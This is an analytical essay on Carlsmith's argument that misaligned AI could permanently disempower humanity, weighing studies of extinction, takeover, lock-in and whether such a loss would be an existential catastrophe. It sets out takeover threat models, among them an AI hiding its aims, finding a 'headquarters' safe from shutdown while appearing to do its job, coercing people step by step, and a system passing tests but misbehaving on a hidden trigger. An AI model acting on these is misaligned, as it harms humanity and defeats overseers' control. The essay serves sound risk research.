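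The team couldn't rule out human extinction from a pandemic. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Engineered diseases might come closer to killing everyone, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to kill them in some other way.

Deliberate heating of the planet was the scenario that came closest to refuting the hypothesis. People could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, RAND's report calls this "a true extinction threat" but adds that it isn't clear how AI would help cause it.

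Vermeer says that none of this could happen by accident, and that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain its power supply and hardware had died.

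He thinks an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, but he finds it plausible that someone could create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. The report concedes that a capable attacker might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known threats. This is a fair objection to treating the study as reassurance about superintelligence. However, no study can test a method that nobody has thought of, and the RAND team did learn from studying the known threats that killing everyone is very difficult, even with the world's entire nuclear arsenal.

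### Would remote populations survive?

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament also doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down remote populations. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 2.13%, while their median for extinction was 0.38%. These medians come from separate questions and may not be fully consistent, but they suggest that the superforecasters expected fewer than one in five such catastrophes to end in extinction.

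The argument is strong if the AI has to find its victims one by one, but it doesn't apply to changes to the air or climate, which affect a remote island as well as a city. Carlsmith warns that an AI indifferent to food, water or a habitable climate could destroy them while doing something else. Such an AI wouldn't meet RAND's first requirement, the objective of causing extinction. RAND expects deliberate effort to be necessary because people would notice and resist an industrial project on that scale. But people who had already lost control could notice it and be unable to stop it.

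### Ruling people instead of killing them

The Existential Risk Observatory's main criticism is that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's roughly nine million inhabitants.

That percentage makes conquest look easier than it was. The Blitz killed about 43,000 civilians in Britain, but Britain fought on. The Dutch commanders surrendered because a German army had already broken into the country and was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. An AI would likewise have to convince people that resistance was hopeless, but a few spectacular attacks might make them more determined to fight.

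An AI could also demand a little at a time. Suppose people value control over their future at 100 units, and the AI can threaten them with a loss of 60. They would do better to refuse a demand for total surrender, even if they were certain the AI would carry out the threat. But if it demanded a concession worth 5, they would do better to give in even if they thought there was only a 10% chance it would carry out the threat, because their expected loss from refusing would be 6. After twenty such concessions, they would have given up all control. People who foresaw this might refuse the first demand, and governments often refuse to negotiate with kidnappers for the same reason.

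Ruling people also requires an AI to do things that killing them doesn't. The table compares the two using RAND's four requirements.

| | Killing everyone | Disempowering nearly everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Extinction | Control, or anything that control would help with |
| Physical systems | Enough to create the threat and reach the survivors | Enough to defeat resistance, again and again |
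| Persuasion and secrecy | Until people can no longer stop the attack | Until it can win openly, and then enough obedience to keep order |
| Running without people | Essential | Unnecessary as long as people do the work |

The last requirement makes disempowerment look easier, because the AI could leave people to run the power stations. But then it would have to keep them alive and working, and they could refuse to cooperate.

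The Germans faced this problem in the Netherlands, which they governed largely through Dutch officials. When about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike in September 1944, the Germans brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed most and blocked food shipments in retaliation. The strike contributed to a famine and didn't end the occupation. Robots could similarly replace workers who refused to cooperate with an AI. An AI that attacked before it had those robots would depend on the people it was trying to rule, so a patient one would probably wait.

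### The argument from the number of copies

Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. Since running a model takes so much less computing power than training it, whoever trains the first AI that can do any job a person can do remotely could use the same amount of computing power to run a huge number of copies:

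copies for one year = training operations / (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

He assumes 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 a second for each copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so

10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million

The AI copies would number more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money and rent more computers.

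Those assumptions were for an AI built around 2036, and current figures give a much smaller population. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Developers rarely publish what it costs to run their models, so suppose that a model uses 500 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, and produces 100 tokens a second. That comes to 10^14 operations a second, the same as Karnofsky's figure. The number of copies is then

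(5 × 10^26) / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 160,000

If a newer model took ten times as much training, the number of copies would be 1.6 million. Hardware often runs a model less efficiently than it trains it, which would lower the number. But copies can work around the clock. If each did as much in an hour as a person does, 160,000 copies would do as much work as 670,000 people working 40 hours a week.

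So a developer could already run a workforce the size of a very large company, but not one that rivals humanity. Karnofsky's conclusion may not require a workforce that large. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* describes an AI takeover as plausible but doesn't treat hundreds of millions of copies as necessary for one. Extra copies also help much less with some bottlenecks than with others. For example, a hundred thousand more programmers could find a lot of security flaws, but they couldn't shorten the time concrete takes to set.

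Karnofsky argues that AI systems could keep people from simply unplugging their servers by finding a "headquarters" where they were safe from shutdown. This might be property that belonged to human allies, or a company's own data centre if the systems could appear to be doing their jobs. They could then build up weapons and alliances until governments hesitated to attack them, as they hesitate today to attack many small countries.

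A lot depends on how early people notice the threat. A data centre is easy to raid when the AI systems running there have only a few allies, but not once they produce a country's medicines and its army guards the site. Karnofsky also assumes from the start that the systems all want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it. His argument is about what they could do together, and it gives no reason to expect them to cooperate.

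### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small forces have sometimes taken over large societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he had conquered an Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

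Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue against the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. The invaders' weapons were better, but not overwhelmingly so, and in several battles Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo guesses that experience made up the difference. The Spanish and Portuguese had already conquered other places and knew what they could get away with, while the Inca emperor apparently didn't expect Pizarro to kidnap him at a meeting.

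Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a kind of diplomacy, in which the invader doesn't have to beat everyone at once because each victory brings allies for the next battle. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Similarly, an AI takeover might begin as a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group would win, and by the end its advisers would be in charge.

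Commenters on the talk give the allies more of the credit. Mexico's peoples were already hostile to one another, and the Tlaxcalans and others wanted help in their own war against the Aztecs, the strongest local power. The Spanish also left most local rulers in place for years and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. This makes the initial victory less impressive as a feat by 500 men, but the outcome is no more comforting, because the Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of their allies as well.

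Disease is the other main point of dispute. Smallpox killed many people on all sides in Mexico, and the Inca empire was in the middle of a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. After critics raised this, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might be possible only "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books. Afonso's success supports his view because it didn't depend on a plague or civil war. But Afonso captured ports and never tried to conquer whole empires, so he gained less control over other people than the conquerors of Mexico and the Inca empire did.

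Kokotajlo estimates that between six and twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He doesn't think these failures change much, since there were no other empires there as large as those of the Aztecs and Incas. But we can't work out how often a small force wins from three successes, all by Europeans within about 30 years. People also begin with advantages over AI that the Aztecs didn't have over the Spaniards. The Aztecs hadn't built the Spaniards, couldn't inspect or retrain them, and didn't own the ships that brought reinforcements.

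### What coups can tell us

Coups offer many more cases. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* counts 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. About 54% of attempts succeeded, or 41% if we count the conspiracies as failures.

Pew Research Center reported in 2017 that only a quarter of the 24 coup attempts so far that decade had succeeded, compared with well over half of those between 1946 and 1969.

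These rates don't measure how easy it is to overthrow a government, because plotters choose when to act. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that a failed coup can mean prison, exile or death, so nobody tries without some assurance of success. It counts 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, or about one for every 25 years of a country's history. An AI that waited for a good opportunity might also have a high success rate, but only because it made no attempts the rest of the time.

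Coup plotters also start inside the state. The political scientists Powell and Thyne define a coup as an attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat its leader, and count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Plotters who succeed take over an army, a tax office and a police force that already work. This makes coups a poor comparison for an AI that has escaped onto rented servers, but a better one for an AI that already runs a ministry's computers or an army's drones.

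Even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants who will obey. *AI-enabled coups* argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power, including in established democracies. The report is about people who misuse AI, which Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover. But if machines did the soldiers' work, a misaligned AI that controlled the machines would have as little need to win over officers as a human coup leader would.

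Premise 5 would require far more than one coup. If an AI had to overthrow the governments of ten major powers, and had an independent 54% chance of succeeding in each, it would overthrow all ten only about 0.2% of the time. Its chances would be much higher if all ten armies used AI systems that shared a fault.

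## Whether the loss would be permanent

An AI that overthrew every major government would still have to stay in power. Premise 5 is false if people eventually regain control, so the argument needs a reason to think that AI rule would last much longer than human regimes have.

### What permanence requires

Suppose that people under AI rule have a 1% chance of regaining power each year. Their position looks hopeless in any one year, but the chance that they recover within a century is

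1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

For the loss to have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly chance of recovery must be about one in 10,000. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it must be about one in ten million.

These figures assume that the chance of recovery stays the same every year, but it could fall as the rulers became more secure. Suppose it starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year. People would have about a 40% chance of ever recovering, and nearly all of that comes in the first 50 years. So AI rulers could be quite insecure at first and still be more likely than not to rule forever. This depends on the chance continuing to fall, because if it levelled off at 0.1% a year, people would almost certainly recover within 10,000 years.

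If everyone died, the chance would be zero from the start. The harder question is what would happen if people survived.

### Why AI rule could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make the most detailed case that control could last. They argue that if AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, it would be feasible to build institutions that pursued almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They make no claim about how likely anyone is to build such institutions.

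One argument for permanence starts with the reasons governments have fallen in the past. Foreign armies defeat them, as happened to Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Leaders die, and their successors have other ideas. New technology spreads new values, as printing helped spread Protestantism. Soldiers and officials change sides. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and one that ran on loyal AI systems wouldn't need human soldiers or officials.

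AI systems also don't age, but this may do less to keep them in power than one might expect. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. An AI that didn't age would still face rivals and rebels.

Backups seem more useful, because an AI could keep copies of itself, and of everything it needed to rebuild, in so many places that no local disaster could destroy them all. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten people mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, and an AI with nuclear power wouldn't need crops. An AI could also preserve its goals in much more detail than a written constitution can. For example, it could start up an original copy of itself and ask what the copy thinks about a new technology, whereas nobody can ask the people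 who wrote the Bible.

A dominant institution could also watch for resistance. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, one full-time AI watcher for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world economy produces. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need this much surveillance. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or leaving for uninhabited parts of space.

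The rulers could do this in stages, first making themselves secure for a few decades, then using that time to make themselves secure for centuries. The yearly chance of recovery would fall over time, as in the second example above.

### Could a misaligned AI keep its own successors loyal?

*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about institutions whose AI systems share their goals. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if alignment isn't solved, misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world, but they don't discuss whether that rule would be stable. A misaligned ruler would face its own alignment problem, because it would need its copies and successors to keep its goals.

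An AI ruler trying to keep other AI systems loyal would have some advantages over the people who had failed to align it. It could use exact copies of itself, and it wouldn't have to build anything more intelligent than itself. If it had no rivals, it could spend years testing each new system. But a disloyal system might pass every test and misbehave only when it saw something the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Competing AI rulers would also have less time for testing, since a cautious one could fall behind the others.

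The goals of even exact copies might diverge. An AI has to learn about the world to act in it, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be, what it learns could change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often to a trusted state and having several copies vote on important decisions. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of drifting towards the same new goal. If the chances are independent, a majority of 11 copies will drift only about 0.03% of the time. But if the same argument would persuade them all, voting leaves the chance at 10%.

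An institution that feared such arguments might be able to protect itself by banning philosophy, or even by stopping all technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, though they are less sure of this than of its ability to store information or defeat opponents.

### Who would take over next

Even if AI rule were unstable, people might never get their power back. Human empires have risen and fallen for thousands of years without chimpanzees gaining power.

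| What happens to the AI rulers | Who would probably gain |
|---|---|
| Their goals drift | The same systems, now with different goals |
| They fight each other | The winning AI, unless one side needs people's help |
| They can't manage without human workers | People, for as long as this lasts |
| One fault disables nearly all of them | People, if they can still run things themselves |
| Human rebels capture the machines | The rebels, who may be very few |

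Drift would help people only if the new goals happened to favour them. When the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco died in 1975, his chosen successor helped to dismantle the regime, and Spain held free elections within two years. But that successor was a person who had to live among Spaniards and needed their support. An AI whose goals drifted at random could end up with almost any goals, and most of them would give it no reason to return power to people. Drift through moral reflection is more hopeful, since an AI might conclude that people should have a say, but a ruler determined to keep its original goals could forbid such reflection.

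Wars between AI systems would mostly pass power from one to another. Coups are a rough human comparison. They have succeeded about once every 50 years in the average country, but many only replaced one small group of rulers with another. Suppose AI regimes have a 1% chance of falling each year, and power returns to people in one out of 20 falls. People would then have a 0.05% chance of regaining power each year. Over 1,000 years, about ten AI regimes would fall, and there would still be a 61% chance that people never regained power.

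People can remove a ruler much more easily if it depends on them. In October 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, the security forces held back, and the regime collapsed within months. An AI ruler would face the same danger until robots replaced its human technicians and soldiers, so people would probably have their best chance of regaining control early on.

Even long after a takeover, a fault that disabled nearly every AI system at once could return power to people. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, because a hack might do more damage if power were very centralized. A single AI ruler might therefore be harder to overthrow than a group of rivals, but its fall would be more likely to leave nobody in charge. People would then have to restart the power stations and farms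 themselves. Their chances would be much better ten years after the takeover than 200 years after it, when nobody alive would have done such work.

Successful rebels might also keep the machines for themselves, in which case most people would still have no power. Premise 5 is about power lost to misaligned AI, so a human dictator who seized the AI's army might make the premise false without improving most people's lives. Bales makes the related point that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a loss of democratic control.

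### Losses that people could reverse but don't

People could reverse some losses only by taking extremely harmful steps, such as shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. Carlsmith also imagines an AI with weapons so powerful that continuing to fight it would be extremely destructive. In either case, people might decide to accept the loss.

People could keep putting off recovery forever, even if it would be worth the sacrifice in the long run. Suppose that the generation that destroyed every computer would lose 100 units of well-being, and that freedom from the AI is worth 30 units to each generation, starting with that one. Over four generations, the gain is 120 and the loss is 100. But the first generation loses 70 overall, so it has a reason to leave the job to its children, who will be in the same position. The sacrifice would probably also grow as people forgot how to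 live without the machines.

Such a loss isn't necessarily permanent. A desperate or unusually generous generation might accept the sacrifices needed to regain control, and over thousands of years even a small yearly chance of this adds up. The loss would become permanent if regaining control became impossible, for instance because the AI had spread to places that people couldn't reach.

In other cases, people could easily regain control but don't want to. Imagine a misaligned system that deceived its owners to gain control of a country's farms. People have since discovered the deception, and engineers could replace the system within a month, but food is cheap and voters keep electing parties that leave it alone. If the engineers would remove the system once most voters wanted it gone, the voters still have power over it, and this is not disempowerment even if they leave it there for a thousand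 years. But if the system also controls the news and makes sure that voters never change their minds, their right to remove it gives them very little power.

These cases make it hard to define permanence by what is possible. An AI that could hand back power but never will has taken it permanently. Carlsmith points out a similar problem in defining humanity's potential by the futures that remain open. A good future might be "open" to an AI ruler in the sense that it could choose one, just as anyone standing by a window could jump out, but this doesn't make the choice likely.

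Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by defining lock-in in terms of the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilizations like ours. By that standard, a loss is permanent if recovery is very unlikely, even if it remains physically possible. They admit, though, that their definition doesn't distinguish a society that made a rash decision from a thoughtful one that stays open to changing its mind but probably won't. The definition would therefore count the contented voters as locked in, so for premise 5 we also need to know whether people's wishes would make any difference.

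### Thorstad's doubt

Thorstad's review of Carlsmith's report shows how much can depend on permanence. He gave premise 4 a probability of 30%, so he thought misaligned systems had a real chance of doing enormous damage once they were easier to build than aligned ones. He also nearly agreed with Carlsmith about premise 6. But he gave premise 5 only 0.5% because he doubted that disempowerment would be *permanent*.

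Thorstad's figure is less extreme than it looks if recovery is always possible. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI systems take control, at least for a while, and that the loss counts as permanent if it lasts 1,000 years. A 0.44% chance of recovery each year would then lower the probability of premise 5 to 0.5%. Recovery would still take more than 200 years on average, so someone could accept Thorstad's figure and still expect AI rule, if it began, to last a very long time.

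But this result depends heavily on treating the recovery rate as known. If there is a 10% chance that AI rulers could make recovery impossible, premise 5 has a probability of at least 4%, eight times Thorstad's figure. To keep his estimate at 0.5%, he would have to be almost certain that such complete control is infeasible or that hardly any AI would want it.

Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent that wants some power may not want total and permanent control. Suppose that only one AI ruler in 20 would try to rule forever, and that one in four of those would succeed. With the same 40% chance of an initial takeover, the probability of premise 5 is again 0.5%.

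AI systems with modest aims are less likely to attempt a takeover, so the ones that succeed will disproportionately be those that wanted a great deal of power. Thorstad's point about motives is therefore a better reason to doubt that AI systems will take control than to expect them to give it up. The main exception is an AI that takes control for a limited purpose, such as preventing anyone from switching it off before it finishes a ten-year project. It might have no use for power once the project is finished, although people would regain control only if they were still alive and able to govern themselves.

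## Whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe

Premise 6 is that it would be an existential catastrophe if AI systems permanently took power from nearly everyone. Most of Carlsmith's reviewers found this easy to accept, but whether it is true depends on how we measure the value of a future and on what the AI systems would do with the future they controlled.

### Four ways to measure the loss

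Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith notes that Ord deliberately leaves open how the futures available to us determine that potential. It could be the value of the best future we can still reach, or the expected value of following the best possible policy. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also considers the future's expected value given how people will probably behave, and the value it actually turns out to have.

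These measures can give different answers about the same event. In one of Greaves's cases, a global dictatorship has about a 1% chance of ever falling. Suppose the dictators are AI systems and the chance is this low because people will probably never unite against them, though a united revolt would have a 60% chance of success. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best possible future is worth 100, the future's expected value before the takeover was 40, or 90 if people made the best choices. Permanent AI rule is worth 2, and a successful revolt would restore people's earlier prospects.

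| Measure | Before | After | Is it a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best future still possible | 100 | 100 | No |
| Expected value if people make the best choices | 90 | 55 | Probably not, since 39% is lost |
| Expected value | 40 | 2.4 | Yes, since 94% is lost |
| Value of the future that actually follows | Unknown | 2, unless a revolt succeeds | Almost certainly, but nobody can be sure at the time |

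Greaves rejects the first two measures. The first, the value of the best possible future, hardly ever falls, because almost any future remains physically possible after almost any event. The second assumes that people make the best choices, so it leaves out disasters that are so bad because people won't make those choices. The last measure oddly counts helping someone across the road as an existential catastrophe if a long chain of accidents leads from it to a dictatorship a century later.

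Greaves prefers a definition based on expected value, but Carlsmith points out that this also has odd results. If we learned that the universe was much smaller than we thought, we would expect much less value from the future, so learning this could count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves discusses a similar case in which people living under a dictatorship hope to overthrow it, then discover that it has secretly made itself permanent. The discovery lowers their expectations, but the damage was done when the dictatorship became permanent. She suggests counting only what an event would cause, not what it would be evidence for. This also resolves Carlsmith's example, because our discovery wouldn't cause the universe to be small.

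Even with this repair, the answer depends on how good the future would have been without the takeover. Greaves compares the loss with what extinction would destroy:

(expected value before − expected value after) / (expected value before − value after extinction)

In the example above, the loss is about 94%. But someone who thinks people would waste most of their opportunities might put the expected value before the takeover at 4, which makes the loss only about 50%, even if they agree about everything the AI systems would do. Greaves thinks a threshold of 50% or 90% would be reasonable, so the two of them might disagree about premise 6 just because they chose different thresholds.

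### Why AI goals might leave so little of value

In arguing for premise 6, Carlsmith expects the AI systems' goals to be "orthogonal to what we ultimately care about". He worries about what happens when a very powerful system pursues such a goal as hard as it can, even if the system isn't evil.

A marketing manager who cares only about clicks on a website does little harm. If an AI with the same goal controlled the world's industry, it would have a reason to turn farmland and power stations into machinery for producing clicks, and no reason to keep music or children unless they produced clicks. The AIs in Carlsmith's example are also unconscious, so they wouldn't enjoy the clicks.

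Goals that sound much better could still go badly wrong. An AI that wanted people to be happy, but didn't care about variety or truth, might give everyone the same pleasant dream forever. Carlsmith thinks only a small range of goals would be good to pursue to such an extreme, and that these goals are closely tied to the details of being human. People who study AI risk call this idea the fragility of value.

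It is hard to know how far to take the idea that a future shaped by values different from ours would be nearly worthless. People's values differ too, and most of us don't think this about a future shaped by a kind stranger. But the stranger has a great deal in common with us, including a body, a childhood and a need for company, and an AI might have none of these. Carlsmith accepts that important questions remain open here.

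### Would a cleverer AI have better goals?

Carlsmith doesn't find it plausible that an intelligent enough AI would work out what is right and then do it. To behave well, an AI would have to care about what is right as well as know it. If you program an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing. It won't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, even after it has learned what people mean by "good".

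The chess example shows only that high intelligence and a strange goal can go together. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the general version of this claim, that in principle almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith acknowledges that the minds people actually build could still tend towards similar goals, a point he first heard from the philosopher David Chalmers.

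Intelligent agents might also learn to cooperate because it benefits them. Carlsmith takes this possibility more seriously, but he doubts that it would help the weak as much as they would like. Cooperation benefits an agent most when the other side can return a favour or retaliate, and permanently disempowered people might be able to do neither. Intelligent humans have often committed atrocities against people in that position.

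Aschenbrenner is more hopeful. He calls evolution a "very naive, dumb optimization algorithm", but it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, and he asks why AI training shouldn't do the same. He sees no way to tell the two situations apart in advance, so he halves the probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

Carlsmith replies that a system trained to maximize clicks obviously wouldn't end up with anything like human morality. If Aschenbrenner agreed but still couldn't say whose values were better, Carlsmith would suspect him of a much more general scepticism about morality. Carlsmith himself thinks the right values for us to pursue depend closely on what we happen to care about. On that view, an AI that cares about other things will almost certainly have worse values by our standards. Someone who believes in moral truths that don't depend on us can be more optimistic,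 because an AI might understand those truths better than we do, but they would still have to explain why it would act on them.

The click-maximizer is also an unusually favorable example for Carlsmith's argument. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and their developers then train them to be helpful, so their goals might be much closer to ours than the click-maximizer's are. They might still not be close enough if the models later controlled everything, but a 95% probability for premise 6 needs more support than this example provides.

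### Would people only lose to a slightly misaligned AI?

Another reason for optimism, according to Aschenbrenner, is that people would fight much harder against a terrible AI than against a mediocre one. For example, people stopped the Nazis but have tolerated climate change. So if an AI does take over, he thinks it will probably be one that people didn't mind very much.

Suppose half of all misaligned systems are terrible and half are only slightly wrong. People stop 90% of the terrible ones and 20% of the others. Of the systems that remain, about 89% are only slightly wrong. But if people can stop only 20% of the terrible ones, the figure falls to 50%, the same as at the start, and a takeover is no evidence of how bad the system is.

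Carlsmith thinks the second situation is more likely. He expects that in most worlds where the first five premises are true, people wanted very much to stop the takeover and couldn't. Deception would also weaken Aschenbrenner's argument, because people can't fight a terrible AI harder than a mediocre one if the two look the same until the AI has won.

Aschenbrenner's example of slight misalignment is an AI that tries to "maximize GDP" and understands what GDP is, so it doesn't just falsify the statistics. He expects the result to be fairly good for people, with some flaws, such as too little opera. He thinks society already does something similar, and that the AI might even do better because it would be more likely to settle space while people stayed on Earth and grew decadent. He compares a typical AI takeover to an election won by a party you dislike.

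Carlsmith guesses that he wouldn't like this future much, because pursuing GDP so hard would break the link between GDP and human welfare. GDP includes investment, for example, so factories that built more factories could make it grow for centuries without producing anything people wanted. Voters can also remove a party at the next election, and five years without much opera would be a minor loss. But under premise 5, people could never correct this mistake or any of the others.

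Part of this disagreement is about people rather than AI. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Aschenbrenner about how well the future would go if humans kept control, but he grants that losing control would seem less serious to someone who was pessimistic enough about this.

### If the AI systems' own lives matter

Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe may also depend on the welfare of the AI systems themselves, since some of them might be conscious, with lives that go well or badly for them. Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, AI replacing humans as the dominant species need not be a catastrophe, provided that the AI also has the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. On this view, what matters is that large numbers of beings have good lives throughout the long future. Even an AI without feelings could bring this about by creating beings that have them.

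Suppose a future full of flourishing AI systems would be worth 40, the same as the human future, and any other AI future would be worth 2. If there is a 15% chance that the systems will flourish, the expected value of the AI future is 7.7. This is a loss of 81%, which would count as an existential catastrophe if the threshold were a 50% loss, but not if it were 90%. A chance that the systems would suffer on a huge scale would make the expected loss larger, and could make the takeover worse than extinction.

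Nobody knows what should replace the 15%. Carlsmith writes that we have "very little idea" how to identify which artificial systems deserve which kinds of moral concern. It would therefore be reckless to build our successors and just hope they are happy.

Some people would accept human extinction in exchange for successors they considered better. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an essay in which Ginevra Lily Davis calls humanity an "intermediary step" whose purpose is to create AI. Teslo doesn't think this view is common, but she has heard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for everyone to disappear if something better took our place.

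Tarsney's review raises a milder possibility, that people should perhaps have given the AI systems power anyway. Carlsmith agrees that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems might have just claims to political rights and autonomy. He is also uneasy about training or forcing a system to serve us if it doesn't want to.

If people had kept conscious AI systems as property, a revolt by those systems might be partly justified. But their claim to freedom, or to a share of power, would not entitle them to rule everyone else forever. Justice for the AI systems would make premise 6 false only if the future they created was also good enough, or if fair treatment mattered enough to outweigh what people had lost.

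### Would the AI systems let people live?

How much people would lose also depends on whether they survive. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that an AI that was truly indifferent to people would kill them all. It could use the energy in living things, and even if it left them alone, the Earth would freeze if it surrounded the sun with solar panels. It would also have a reason to kill people because they might build a second superintelligence to compete with it. People might be useful to it for a while, as horses were to people, but the number of horses fell sharply once there were cars.

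Christiano replied in the comments that billions of deaths were closer to 50% likely than 99%. He guessed that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources, mostly because it would slow the AI's expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on animals, fictional characters and gods they don't believe in. An AI would therefore need to care about people only a tiny amount to spare them, and Christiano saw many ways it might.

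He thought mass death was more likely for other reasons. A weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to win, or several AI systems might be at war and unable to risk even a few days' delay. Soares expects one system to win quickly, so he is less worried about long wars between AI systems. But he thinks making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

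A small share of the universe can also be a large amount. Suppose an AI values everything it could reach at a billion units, and would lose one unit by sparing people. It will spare them only if it values their survival at more than one unit, and we can't tell whether it does just from knowing that the loss is a billionth of the total.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that AI systems that took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little about people or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would reward them for it. But a small motive might not be enough if the systems were impatient, competed with each other or never got round to acting on it.

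He estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion would kill everyone. He adds about 4% for systems that actively want people dead and about 5% for the violence of the takeover itself, which gives roughly a 25% chance of extinction. If people don't go extinct, he expects about 35% of them to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. One commenter thought the chance that AI systems would care even a little was at most 15%, compared with Greenblatt's 85%. The estimates also leave out cases, included in Premise 5, where AI systems gain power through trade and mostly honor their agreements. People would presumably be more likely to survive in those cases.

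Greenblatt and Soares agree that most of the future would be lost even if humans survived. If people kept a billionth of the resources they might otherwise have used, someone who counts everyone who might ever live would see little difference between this and extinction, but someone who cares mainly about people alive today would see an enormous one, averaging about four billion lives by Greenblatt's estimate. Another commenter told Soares that most people are in the second group and care much more about their families than about distant galaxies. Soares thinks they would change their minds on reflection.

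### A comfortable life without power

In Bales's example, people flourish on Earth while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. The case is difficult because nobody in it is suffering, and the people might be healthier, richer and better educated than anyone alive today. Whether they have lost their future depends on whether we count only how well they live or also what humanity could have done with the rest of the galaxy.

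If only welfare counts, and it counts equally everywhere, then whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe depends almost entirely on what the AI systems do with the other stars, and hardly at all on how comfortable people on Earth are. Humanity has lost almost all of what it might have achieved if the AI systems fill the other stars with machines that feel nothing, but the loss may be small if they fill them with happy beings.

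If self-government matters too, people have lost something important even if the rest of the galaxy is full of joy. Teslo describes them as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilization whose direction they no longer choose, and asks what democracy would mean there and how people would be useful to one another. Someone who cares only about good lives on Earth might reply that most people have never had much say in the direction of civilization, and many have been happy anyway.

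Power also has practical value. In 1700, many people saw nothing wrong with slavery, and later generations could abolish it because they still controlled their laws. People under AI rule could discover that they had made an equally terrible mistake and be unable to correct it. They would also have no protection if the AI systems stopped looking after them, so their comfort would be worth less than the same comfort for people who could defend it.

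### Who has to choose?

Carlsmith objects to humans losing power only if the loss is imposed on them. An AI might take over the world against people's will, or people might study the same AI for decades and then agree to let it rule. If the two futures were otherwise identical, a definition of existential catastrophe based on welfare would treat them alike.

Whether humans chose to give up control could still matter for two reasons. People who chose carefully would probably pick an AI with good values, so an imposed takeover is evidence that the AI's values are bad. Many people also think consent matters in itself. They would say, for example, that a doctor is wrong to force an operation on a patient even if it works. Only the second reason would apply if we were certain the AI had good values.

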